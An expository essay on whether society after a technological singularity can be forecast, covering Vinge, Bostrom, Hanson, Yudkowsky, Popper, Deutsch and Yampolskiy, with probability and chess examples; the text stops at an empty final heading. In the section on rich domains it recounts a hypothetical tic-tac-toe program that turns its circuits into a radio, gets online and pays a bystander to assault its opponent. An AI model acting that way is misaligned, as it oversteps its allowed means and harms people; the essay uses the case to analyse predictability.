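# Antipredictions and Expected Surprises in Forecasts of Society after a Technological Singularity

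## What a singularity is and what a forecast of it has to state

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period when machines smarter than humans drive change so fast or so strange that familiar forecasting methods fail. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in print in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The novelist Vernor Vinge made the term popular. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which he expected greater-than-human intelligence to bring about.

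People who take the idea of a singularity seriously disagree about whether anyone can say anything useful about life after one, such as who would own things, what work would pay, and whether there would still be governments. Part of this disagreement is about the world, but a surprising amount is about what "singularity" means and what a forecast is.

Vinge (2005) explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that by a singularity he meant a place where a regularity breaks down or where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. This is a weaker claim than the mathematical term suggests, since a singularity in mathematics is often a place where some quantity becomes infinite. Some critics have dismissed the whole idea as unphysical because of that association, but Vinge's meaning doesn't require anything to become infinite.

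Some growth models do reach infinity in a finite time, though. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses one in which knowledge X grows at the rate dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.05 a year. With φ = 1, growth is exponential and knowledge doubles about every 14 years. With φ = 2, X reaches infinity after 20 years. Few people expect knowledge to become infinite. Sandberg thinks such a model can fit the growth well for a while and then stop applying because a factor it left out becomes dominant.

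Superintelligence means an intelligence well above the best humans in nearly every field. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom required a system that drastically outperforms the best living humans in every way, including scientific creativity, wisdom and, he presumed, social skills. Even a very strong chess program does not qualify. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of, and his candidates ranged from simulated neural networks to brain tissue grown outside a skull.

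An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, with each gain making the next one easier or faster. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beats every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could do the same again. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a compact version, in which an improvement of size δ makes the AI just capable enough to find another of size kδ, which leads to one of size k²δ, and so on. If k stays constant and below 1, the improvements add up to δ/(1 − k), which is twice the first improvement at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. If k stays above 1, the sum has no such ceiling. At k = 1.1, fifty rounds add up to roughly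 1,160 times the first improvement. Real values of k would presumably drift, and the sum doesn't show whether those fifty rounds take a day each or a year each.

### Three claims that come apart

The meaning of "singularity" drifted because there were so many related ideas. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, one of which (the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow) is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to start a proper debate by asking 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects comments from thirteen of them, along with Vinge's replies.

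Bostrom was one of the thirteen, and his comment made the distinction that has lasted. He pointed out that writers were using one word for three separate claims. The first is that technological change will become extremely fast, which he called "Verticality" after the shape of the curve. The second is that superhuman intelligence will exist. The third, unpredictability, is that people today cannot know what comes afterwards. Sandberg later found that his own nine meanings fell mainly into the same three groups, and credited Bostrom.

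A person can accept any one of these without the others. Bostrom, for example, described fast change without superintelligence. He imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule, but with nobody smarter than humans to design things for it. He expected progress there to be very fast by the standards of the day, but he thought the design problems would be hard enough to prevent a singularity.

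Sandberg supplied a model of superintelligence without fast change, in which human intelligence stays flat while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If humans are at 100 on some scale and machines start at 20 and gain 2 points a year, the machines match humans after 40 years and then pass them, without any acceleration. Observers might still perceive a sudden jump, since people are not good at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own.

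A society's future can be unpredictable without fast technological change or superintelligence. Every forecaster can be wrong about a country sliding into civil war, for example, even when no new technology is involved. Fast change and superintelligence together would not necessarily make the future unpredictable either. Bostrom doubted that they would, even assuming both were coming.

Vinge's own position was narrower than his reputation suggests. In his replies, he reduced it to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring kinds of progress that were harder to understand than those of the past. He treated speed as a plausible side effect. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable to us, but he offered it as a conjecture.

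Many later writers have dropped the word "singularity." Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using it because it had too many incompatible meanings. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, describes it as inconsistent and little used among people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend). The term "intelligence explosion" has lasted better. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Someone can accept this claim of a tenfold speedup without taking a position on whether the result is predictable.

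### What a forecaster has to state

After the 1998 comments, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the discussion on an email list. Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once superhumans existed.

The complaint is fair, and it applies to more than Vinge. "There will be a singularity by 2050" gives a reader almost nothing to check. A forecaster has to state which of the three claims is meant, what would count as its coming true, by what date, and with what probability. Vinge did some of this on the email list, where he ranked the outcomes as if he were betting on them. He put a very hard takeoff first and, second, no singularity at all because people never learn to manage complex software. But he gave no probabilities, so readers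 can't tell whether he thought a very hard takeoff was 30% or 90% likely.

To assign probabilities, a forecast needs a partition, which divides all possible outcomes into cases so that exactly one of them must happen. Vinge's broadest division was into no singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. In his 2005 talk he described a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years and a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours. This is nearly a partition, but a transition lasting six months fits none of the cases. A fourth case, for anything between 100 hours and a year, would close the gap if "soft" then means a year or more.

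The principle of indifference is an old rule for spreading probability over the cases. It gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another, so each face of an unexamined die gets one chance in six. It would give each of the four takeoff cases 25%, which is harder to justify because the number of cases depends on how someone chose to divide the possibilities.

A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence in question. Bostrom gave an example with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You do not know which is which, so your prior is 50% that the left urn is the small one. You then draw ball number 7 from the left urn. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, a ratio of 100,000 to 1, so you should now be 99.999% sure that the left urn is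 the small one. If your prior had been one in a million instead of 50%, the same draw would make you only about 9% sure. Little evidence bears directly on the outcome of a singularity, so forecasts of it depend largely on the prior.

Entropy measures how little a prior commits a person to particular outcomes. For a set of probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p, which is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign changed. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. For a given number of cases, H is largest when all of them are equally likely. Sixteen equally likely cases give 4 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one by halving the list each time.

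A maximum-entropy prior is the most spread-out set of probabilities consistent with what is known. If someone knows nothing that distinguishes twenty options, the prior assigns each 5%, as the principle of indifference does. If that person learns only that option A has a 50% chance, the prior assigns A 50% and divides the rest equally among the other nineteen, about 2.6% each.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Good forecasting requires more than calibration. Suppose someone lists twenty forms of government for the year 2100, worded so that exactly one must turn out right, and gives each a 5% chance. Whatever happens, one of the twenty statements, or 5%, will come true. This guarantees perfect calibration even if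 the forecaster knows nothing about politics.

A second forecaster works through many such lists of twenty. On each list she gives one option 62% and the others 2% each, and the options come true at those rates, so she is perfectly calibrated too. But her forecast has an entropy of 2.57 bits, against 4.32 for the flat one, and the difference measures how much more she knows than the first forecaster. It takes many lists to show this. A singularity would presumably happen once, so calibration can be checked only across a forecaster's whole record, not on that one event.

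Spreading belief widely still expresses an opinion. The forecaster with the flat 5%, for example, is 95% sure that any given form of government will not be the one. Yudkowsky made the point to Horgan about the threshold at which AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement. Nobody had a graph of progress towards it, he said, so nobody could know whether it was near or far away. Ignorance widens the range of dates but gives no reason to prefer late ones.

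### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky used the term "antipredictions" for statements of that sort, which sound confident but stay close to a maximum-entropy prior. The term comes from a blog debate between him and Hanson in late 2008 about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, including Yudkowsky's chapter "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc."

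The two men differed mostly in the kind of evidence they trusted. Hanson extrapolated from economic history. He argued that tools help to improve other tools, and that sometimes a set of them improves together in a burst. But such bursts usually end quickly, he said, and no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy by much. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it had not taken over anything. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

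Yudkowsky reasoned from how minds work. Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the thing doing the improving. He thought the arrival of such an AI should be compared with the arrival of animal brains and human brains, and said that farming set too low a standard. He thought trend lines were the wrong tool because an AI smarter than humans would break them. In the later interview with Horgan, he argued that if people could not push machines past the human level, investment in computer chess should have started to bring diminishing returns once the programs passed the best humans, and it had not.

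Hanson and Yudkowsky both had little of the data they needed. Hanson was generalising from at most three bursts of growth, none of which involved a mind redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had a mechanism and some suggestive cases, but no measurement of k.

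## The claim that nothing can be known beyond a singularity

Vinge's claim that nobody can know what follows a singularity began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", and the natural sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. Vinge never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar. John Campbell, the magazine's editor, rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The LessWrong forum page *Vinge law* reproduces Vinge's account from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987).

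Vinge learned from the letter to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to write about them while they are children or in disguise. An author who wants to show how a much smarter character thinks would have to do that thinking himself. Vinge also came to believe that anyone who extrapolates technology far enough runs into the same difficulty, at "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

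Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole in an opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, ten years before the essay that often gets credit for the comparison. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his first attempt at the subject in print. In it, he described the creation of greater intelligences as a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this transition was already troubling science fiction writers, because an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, in a world readers could understand, had to include a nuclear war in between.

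The 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes "an opaque wall across the future" and doesn't mention a black hole. Vinge said that writers of technically careful science fiction felt this wall more and more as their best extrapolations ended in the unknowable. The goldfish that people associate with the essay is also missing, at least from the text he presented at a NASA symposium that year. There he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

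The goldfish comparison was in use by 1998. Vinge still used it in a 2008 conversation, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), where he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two speakers were doing. In an interview with Wired (2012), he discussed the goldfish alongside Mark Twain. His strongest wording is in an earlier interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), where he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

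The comparison with a black hole can support two different claims. One is that a singularity is like the event horizon, the boundary from which no light escapes. Nobody outside a black hole can see past it, and if a singularity is like that, no amount of effort will help a forecaster. The other is that a singularity is like the black hole's centre, where the equations of general relativity stop giving usable answers and physicists respond by looking for a better theory. Vinge told his commenters in 1998 that he had the failure of a simple model in mind, but when talking to Orban in 2008 he sided with the event horizon comparison, more strongly than most people.

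### The argument in steps

Vinge mostly argued by analogy with animals. Written out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. After a singularity, minds much smarter than ours will drive events.
2. We cannot understand minds much smarter than ours.
3. Nobody can predict events without understanding the minds that drive them.
4. So we cannot predict events after a singularity.

Vinge usually left the third step unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because people predict the behaviour of many things they don't understand.

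Vinge defended the claim about understanding by separating two kinds of superhuman mind. In the 1993 essay, "weak superhumanity" means a mind like ours that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Because humans think of a self as one lasting thing with a clear boundary, he thought a world of such minds would be essentially strange to us, however kindly they treated us.

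These statements about the world after a singularity are fairly specific, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can be known about it. Vinge even wrote that people would get their best guesses about that world by thinking about strong superhumanity, an exercise that would be pointless if the claim were true.

### The replies of 1998

Hanson followed the written comments on Vinge's concept with two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members were mostly technology enthusiasts. Together, the participants disputed every step of the argument.

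The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that smarter minds would drive everything. He noted that very intelligent people often have no wish to run other people's lives, and that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. Humans and bacteria can both plausibly be called the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly need different things. Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that humans barely use, leaving parts of human life much as before. Vinge agreed that this was plausible, but worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind in the places humans care about. Max More, another commenter, expected slow institutions to hold the machines back.

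Nielsen thought Vinge's position combined three hypotheses. The "Dominant AI Hypothesis" is that within a few decades AIs will dominate every area in which human superiority used to matter. The "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" is that, if this happens, nobody can predict anything beyond that point. The "Defeatist Hypothesis" is that new technology will enable anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless. Nielsen found the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic, partly because physics and computer science already show that some things are impossible for any machine.

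He also argued that an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American election, but the evidence beforehand justified giving his victory a very high probability. By this standard, an event is totally unpredictable only if no evidence favours any outcome over another, which is a much stronger claim than saying that forecasts will be poor. Nielsen was less confident about predicting society than physics. When asked whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, he said he wasn't sure, since such forecasts are hard enough within the society we have.

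Hanson mainly disputed the claim that we cannot understand smarter minds. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract understanding, an ability humans gained when they acquired general language. Theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and restricted systems, which can't, and humans are general systems. A smarter mind might use concepts nobody has developed yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think it couldn't explain them to us. If one person can't remember enough to understand something, a group can, as groups already do with systems too complex for any one person. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no point beyond which nothing can be known.

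Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made the same point by comparing people to computers. Given enough time and memory, a person can follow any procedure that a computer can, so a superhuman might differ from a human only as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. Sullivan saw a difference in kind between any computer and a wristwatch, but he had seen no evidence that anything surpasses humans in that way.

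I find this persuasive as an answer to the goldfish comparison, but it helps forecasters less than it might seem to. Hanson and Sullivan showed at most that people could understand a superhuman's idea after hearing it, and a forecaster needs to know something about the idea beforehand. A student who can follow a proof when a teacher explains it usually could not have found the proof or predicted that it existed.

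Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, questioned whether predicting posthuman behaviour requires understanding it. Insects don't understand human society, but many of them still predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. A butterfly flees large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humans without knowing what a human is. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to following posthuman thoughts. Such predictions might cover very little, however, just as a cockroach can predict almost nothing that a kitchen's owner would want to know about the kitchen.

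### What follows from total ignorance

Bostrom objected that anyone who believed the world after the singularity was unpredictable would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a good way, because they couldn't tell how present actions would affect what came after. For example, saying that a research project would raise the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 41% is a forecast about what happens after the singularity, and without some such forecast there is no case for funding the project. Bostrom thought some things were predictable, including the broad end states that a superintelligence's values would favour.

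His objection is a problem for anyone who calls the future unknowable and then recommends a policy for it. It does not prove that the future is predictable, since the future could be unknowable even if believing so left us unable to decide what to do. Vinge was in this position. In the 1993 essay he wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions of the singularity, and compared this to the small push that starts an avalanche. He admitted that it might not be clear which push was the right one.

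Sandberg considered the most dangerous version of the singularity to be the one in which people become something wholly different and unknowable. He complained that many discussions of it end with someone announcing that we can't predict anything about the post-singularity world, much as a believer might end one with "the Will of God". Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick both quoted this remark in their contributions to the 1998 comments. It isn't in Sandberg's own contribution, which is about how technology spreads between rich and poor.

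Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans were scolding people who tried to analyse the period after a singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that in a slow transition such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

Yudkowsky made the comment closest to what Sandberg was complaining about, a decade before defending antipredictions against Hanson. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that our assumptions about life come from evolution, human-scale physics and the game theory of mortals, and that none of these would survive. But he also made a forecast in the same comment, that human civilisation would not survive either.

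### Vinge's narrower claim

In his replies, Vinge made the narrower claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Because this claim is relative, a forecaster can still make predictions about a post-singularity society, as long as they have wider uncertainty than usual. The claim is hard to test because it includes no measure of how much wider the uncertainty should be.

Vinge also granted that Hanson's picture had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by a vast amount of unconscious processing. It would seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found fairly imaginable.

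Vinge then attached a 1996 essay about a post-singularity world, introducing it as one "possible flavor of unknowability". The essay describes a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. He expected the nodes to compete, with the losers continuing to take part, much as bacteria swap genes across what we call species and the knowledge of failed companies often passes to others.

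In *Singularity*, an email of 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted the new wording. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he moved the dispute to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now might be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson understood the argument for this to be that progress speeds up as the processors behind it do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

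Vinge (1998) didn't take this up in *Singularity*. He repeated the two-part claim and added that it left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He wrote that he enjoyed speculating about that world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson (1998) gave up the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that "singularity" now meant little more than big changes, and complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come but would not defend them.

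I think Hanson was right that the narrow claim is modest, but too quick to believe Vinge had settled on it. Vinge later told an interviewer, Blaschke, that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". He told Reason magazine that events beyond it are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

The words "on our side" limit the claim to people before the singularity. Vinge told Orban that in 1982 the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything he said except for the word "singularity". Moravec expected to take part in the change and grow smarter along with it, so the transition would seem smooth and quite clear to him. Vinge conceded that his point about unintelligibility may be moot if people do become smarter along the way, but that does not help anyone forecasting now with ordinary human intelligence.

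### Popper, Deutsch and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had already published an argument for a similar conclusion in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), without mentioning superhuman minds. He wrote it against thinkers, Marxists among them, who believed that they had found laws of history. It has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
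2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.

Few people would dispute the first step, since the steam engine and the contraceptive pill clearly changed ordinary life. Popper's argument for the second is almost purely logical. If I could work out today the theory that someone will discover in 2050, I would have discovered it today, and it would no longer be future knowledge. He applied this to any scientific predictor, whether a person, a group or a calculating machine, because none of them can predict its own future results.

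Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge might affect it. He allowed that an economist can predict what will happen under stated conditions, for example that a price ceiling will cause a shortage.

David Deutsch, a physicist who follows Popper, made the argument stricter in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguished prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, the attempt to know what nobody can know yet. He argued that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can predict that outcome or even its probability. People in 1900, for example, assigned no probability to nuclear power or the internet, not even a low one, because they had not thought of either.

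Deutsch reached this position while rejecting Vinge's view of minds. He argues that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so an AI could be faster than us or have more memory but could not have thoughts we could never understand. If he is right, the goldfish comparison is wrong, but the future is still unpredictable.

The usual reply is that a forecaster doesn't need to know what a discovery will be in order to leave room for it. Suppose she wants the probability that a certain country will still have a parliament in 2060. Call that event E, and let K be the event that some discovery she can't imagine changes the country's politics. Then

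P(E) = P(K) × P(E given K) + P(not K) × P(E given not K).

Suppose she gives K a 30% chance of happening, and the parliament an 80% chance of surviving if it doesn't. If she has no idea what the discovery would do, P(E given K) could be anything from 0 to 1. Her probability that the parliament survives then lies between 56% and 86%, which is vague but still useful. Popper's argument, as he stated it, therefore does not rule out probabilistic forecasts.

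The range widens as new knowledge comes to matter more. If she raises K to 95%, it runs from 4% to 99%, which is almost useless to her. Such a high figure seems most reasonable during a singularity, when machines make discoveries faster than people ever have. The range narrows again only if she knows something about what discoveries tend to do, and on some questions she does. For example, she can be fairly sure that the parliament won't have exactly 412 seats, because hardly any discovery would push a country towards that number.

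Deutsch would object that she can't justify the 30% or the 95% either. I think this goes too far, because people make calibrated forecasts of elections and prices a year ahead, and new knowledge can affect those too. But hardly anyone has a comparable record over fifty years, so the evidence against Deutsch is weakest for forecasts as long-range as those of a post-singularity society.

### Whether this unpredictability is new

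Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who works on digital contracts, objected that unpredictability does not set a singularity apart. If the word means a point past which we can't predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. He thought futurists had always been bad at their job. Hardly anyone in the 1440s pictured a society in which most people could read, and few people in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. Szabo called such changes "unpredictably unpredictable", because nobody could say beforehand where forecasting would fail, whereas believers in the singularity say in advance where it will.

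Readers of his blog answered that markets and weather are not unpredictable in the sense Vinge needed. Share prices have tended to rise over the long run, and the size of their swings follows a rough pattern. Climate scientists argue over a few degrees of warming, and none of them thinks a million degrees is possible. If life after a singularity were only as unpredictable as the stock market, forecasters could say quite a lot about it.

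One of these readers defended Vinge by arguing that a maximum-entropy prior is our best guess past the singularity. He listed as open questions whether there would be any humans, whether economic growth would shoot upwards, and whether the singularity would disappoint and people would just have better phones.

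## Why a smarter agent's actions surprise us while its results may not

A person can consider a smarter agent's possible next actions almost equally likely and still be nearly certain what it will achieve. Yudkowsky argued this with a chess example in his October 2008 essay "Expected Creative Surprises", posted shortly before his debate with Hanson. He described himself as a very weak player who averaged about two games a year, and imagined playing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion.

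If Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's every move, he could play at least as well as Kasparov by making the moves he predicted. He plays far worse, so he can't predict every move. Exact prediction would take more than Kasparov's skill at chess, because the predictor would also have to foresee Kasparov's mistakes.

Yudkowsky could still predict that Kasparov would win the game and wouldn't choose a move that let Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next turn. He could also predict that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight. Kasparov probably wouldn't leave his queen where Yudkowsky could take it, though he might have a reason to sacrifice it that Yudkowsky had missed.

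### The master and the machine

Yudkowsky then imagined a second opponent, a computer. For each position, he estimates how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

The machine is even weaker than Yudkowsky, because he would always play the best move he could see and the machine plays it only some of the time. If it has a 5% chance on each turn of picking a move that loses the game, its chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

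The two opponents also differ in what an unexpected move means. Suppose an amateur sees that her opponent could sacrifice his queen. She can't work out whether the sacrifice would succeed, and gives it a 10% chance. If it does work, she thinks a master would play it half the time. If it doesn't, she thinks he would play it only 1% of the time, by mistake. Her forecast that the master will sacrifice the queen is then

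0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 5.9%.

A machine built from her forecasts also plays the sacrifice 5.9% of the time, but it is equally likely to play it whether or not the sacrifice works. When the machine plays it, she learns nothing about the position, so she still thinks there is a 90% chance that her opponent has lost its queen for nothing. When the master plays it, the probability that it works rises from 10% to 0.05/0.059, or about 85%.

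This can happen because the amateur hasn't worked out all the consequences of what she knows. The rules of chess determine whether the sacrifice works. If she could calculate that far, her forecast for the master would be either 50% or 1%, and a machine built from it would sacrifice the queen mostly when that was a good idea. Because she can't, she learns something about the position from the master's choice.

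Surprise therefore has at least two measures. One is how improbable the move was, which is −log₂(0.059), or about 4.1 bits, for both opponents. The other is how far the move changes her beliefs. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) recommends a measure of this kind, called Bayesian surprise. For her belief about whether the sacrifice works, it is about 2.2 bits against the master and zero against the machine.

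Yudkowsky called the kind of surprise that the master produces a "creative surprise", meaning an action the observer did not foresee that serves the actor's goal better than the actions the observer had thought of. In another essay in the same series, he described it as an idea that ranks high in someone's order of preference but low in the order in which they would search. In his example of the car engine, an engineer who knew only horse-drawn carriages might be 99.99% sure that a good vehicle is not on fire, so he would consider designs involving fire very late, if at all. If someone pours fuel into a carriage, lights it and it explodes, the engineer learns nothing. If it drives off, he gets a creative surprise, but the carriage still does what he wants a carriage to do.

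### Vingean uncertainty and rich domains

Vingean uncertainty, named after Vernor Vinge, means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will get. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, explains the term with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Once Deep Blue's programmers had made it better at chess than they were, they could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards positions it rated as wins because they had built it to do that. The entry rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

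The idea works best in what Yudkowsky and others call a rich domain, which has too many possible strategies for us to search and no firm limits on what can be achieved. Tic-tac-toe is the standard example of a domain that isn't rich. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and many children learn never to lose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, so extra intelligence brings no better result.

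Tic-tac-toe also shows that a move can be unpredictable without being clever. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides then play correctly, so a perfect player might start anywhere, and an opponent who can't guess where can still force a draw.

Chess has far too many strategies for anyone to search them all, but its rules set some firm limits. Even the most brilliant player cannot deliver checkmate with only a king. A chess match in the real world allows more options than the game itself, since a player could bribe the referee or drug the opponent. Even a tic-tac-toe program might have options beyond the board. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, such a program turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player.

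In a rich domain, people might not recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it. Arbital's example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its rooms. The family could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics of gases that it relies on. Hanson may still be right that people can understand a superhuman's ideas once someone explains them, but the explanation would have to include the physics they lack.

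### How much the impossibility argument proves

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned the chess reasoning into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

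The proof rules out little beyond perfect prediction. Someone who predicted 999 of every 1,000 decisions correctly would not contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that people can still do better than random guessing and might learn to predict an overall outcome with some certainty without learning the steps towards it.

The third step has a gap even for perfect prediction. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess could predict a chess program's next move by running an exact copy of the program on the same position, provided it doesn't use random numbers. She and her computer together play as well as the program, so the argument holds for the pair, but it doesn't show that she is any good at chess. The proof supports the claim that predicting every decision takes at least as much computing ability as making the decisions, wherever that ability comes from.

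Yampolskiy also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, since a mind a thousand times smarter than ours would have no new winning strategy. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone. Engineers don't need to know which action a machine will take if they can show that every action it could take is harmless. Showing this would be very hard in a complex domain, but the difficulty would come from the domain rather than from the machine's unpredictability.

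### When surprise is a sign of skill

Bad players also make surprising moves. Suppose the amateur plays a stranger who is equally likely to be a master or a beginner, and that 6% of masters' moves and 30% of beginners' moves look terrible to her. When the stranger plays such a move, the odds that he is a beginner rise to five to one, a probability of 83%, so the surprise on its own is evidence against skill.

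If her opponent won the game, she would change her mind, though less than one might expect. If beginners beat her one time in five and masters 99 times in 100, a loss would bring her back to almost exactly even odds. Kasparov's strange moves are frightening because he has a long record of winning. Without such a record, an observer can't tell a creative surprise from a blunder until the result is known.

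This fits a psychological account of surprise in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018), which argues that an observation is surprising when it undermines the model a person was using and suggests that something else caused the event. The amateur learns from her surprise that she was wrong about the stranger or the position, but not in which direction.

Arbital adds that a program less capable than a human can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to examine, and suggests that most stories about surprising programs fit this description. An AI baffling its makers is therefore weak evidence that it is smarter than they are.

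### Why the forecast needs a goal

The forecast that Kasparov will win assumes that he wants to. Suppose he would win 99% of the games he tried to win and 1% of the games he tried to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. If the amateur is 95% sure that he is trying to win, she should give him a 94% chance of winning. If she thinks he is equally likely to be trying to win or to lose, she should give him a 50% chance. That second forecast would stay at 50% even if he became a better player, because he would also become better at losing on purpose.

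An observer can sometimes infer an agent's goal from what it has achieved before. If an unknown chess program keeps checkmating its opponents, it is probably aiming for checkmate and will probably achieve it in the next game. The inference is weaker when the next situation differs from all the earlier ones.

People can also recognise a means without knowing the end it serves. Arbital describes people finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could reasonably guess that the cables carry power efficiently, even with no idea what the power is for. This is a prediction about a smarter agent, but they still would not know whether the machine was a hospital or a weapon.

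Even when we know an agent's goal, we can predict only part of the outcome. Yudkowsky could predict that a game with Kasparov playing black would end in a winning position for black, but not where the white bishop would be standing.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

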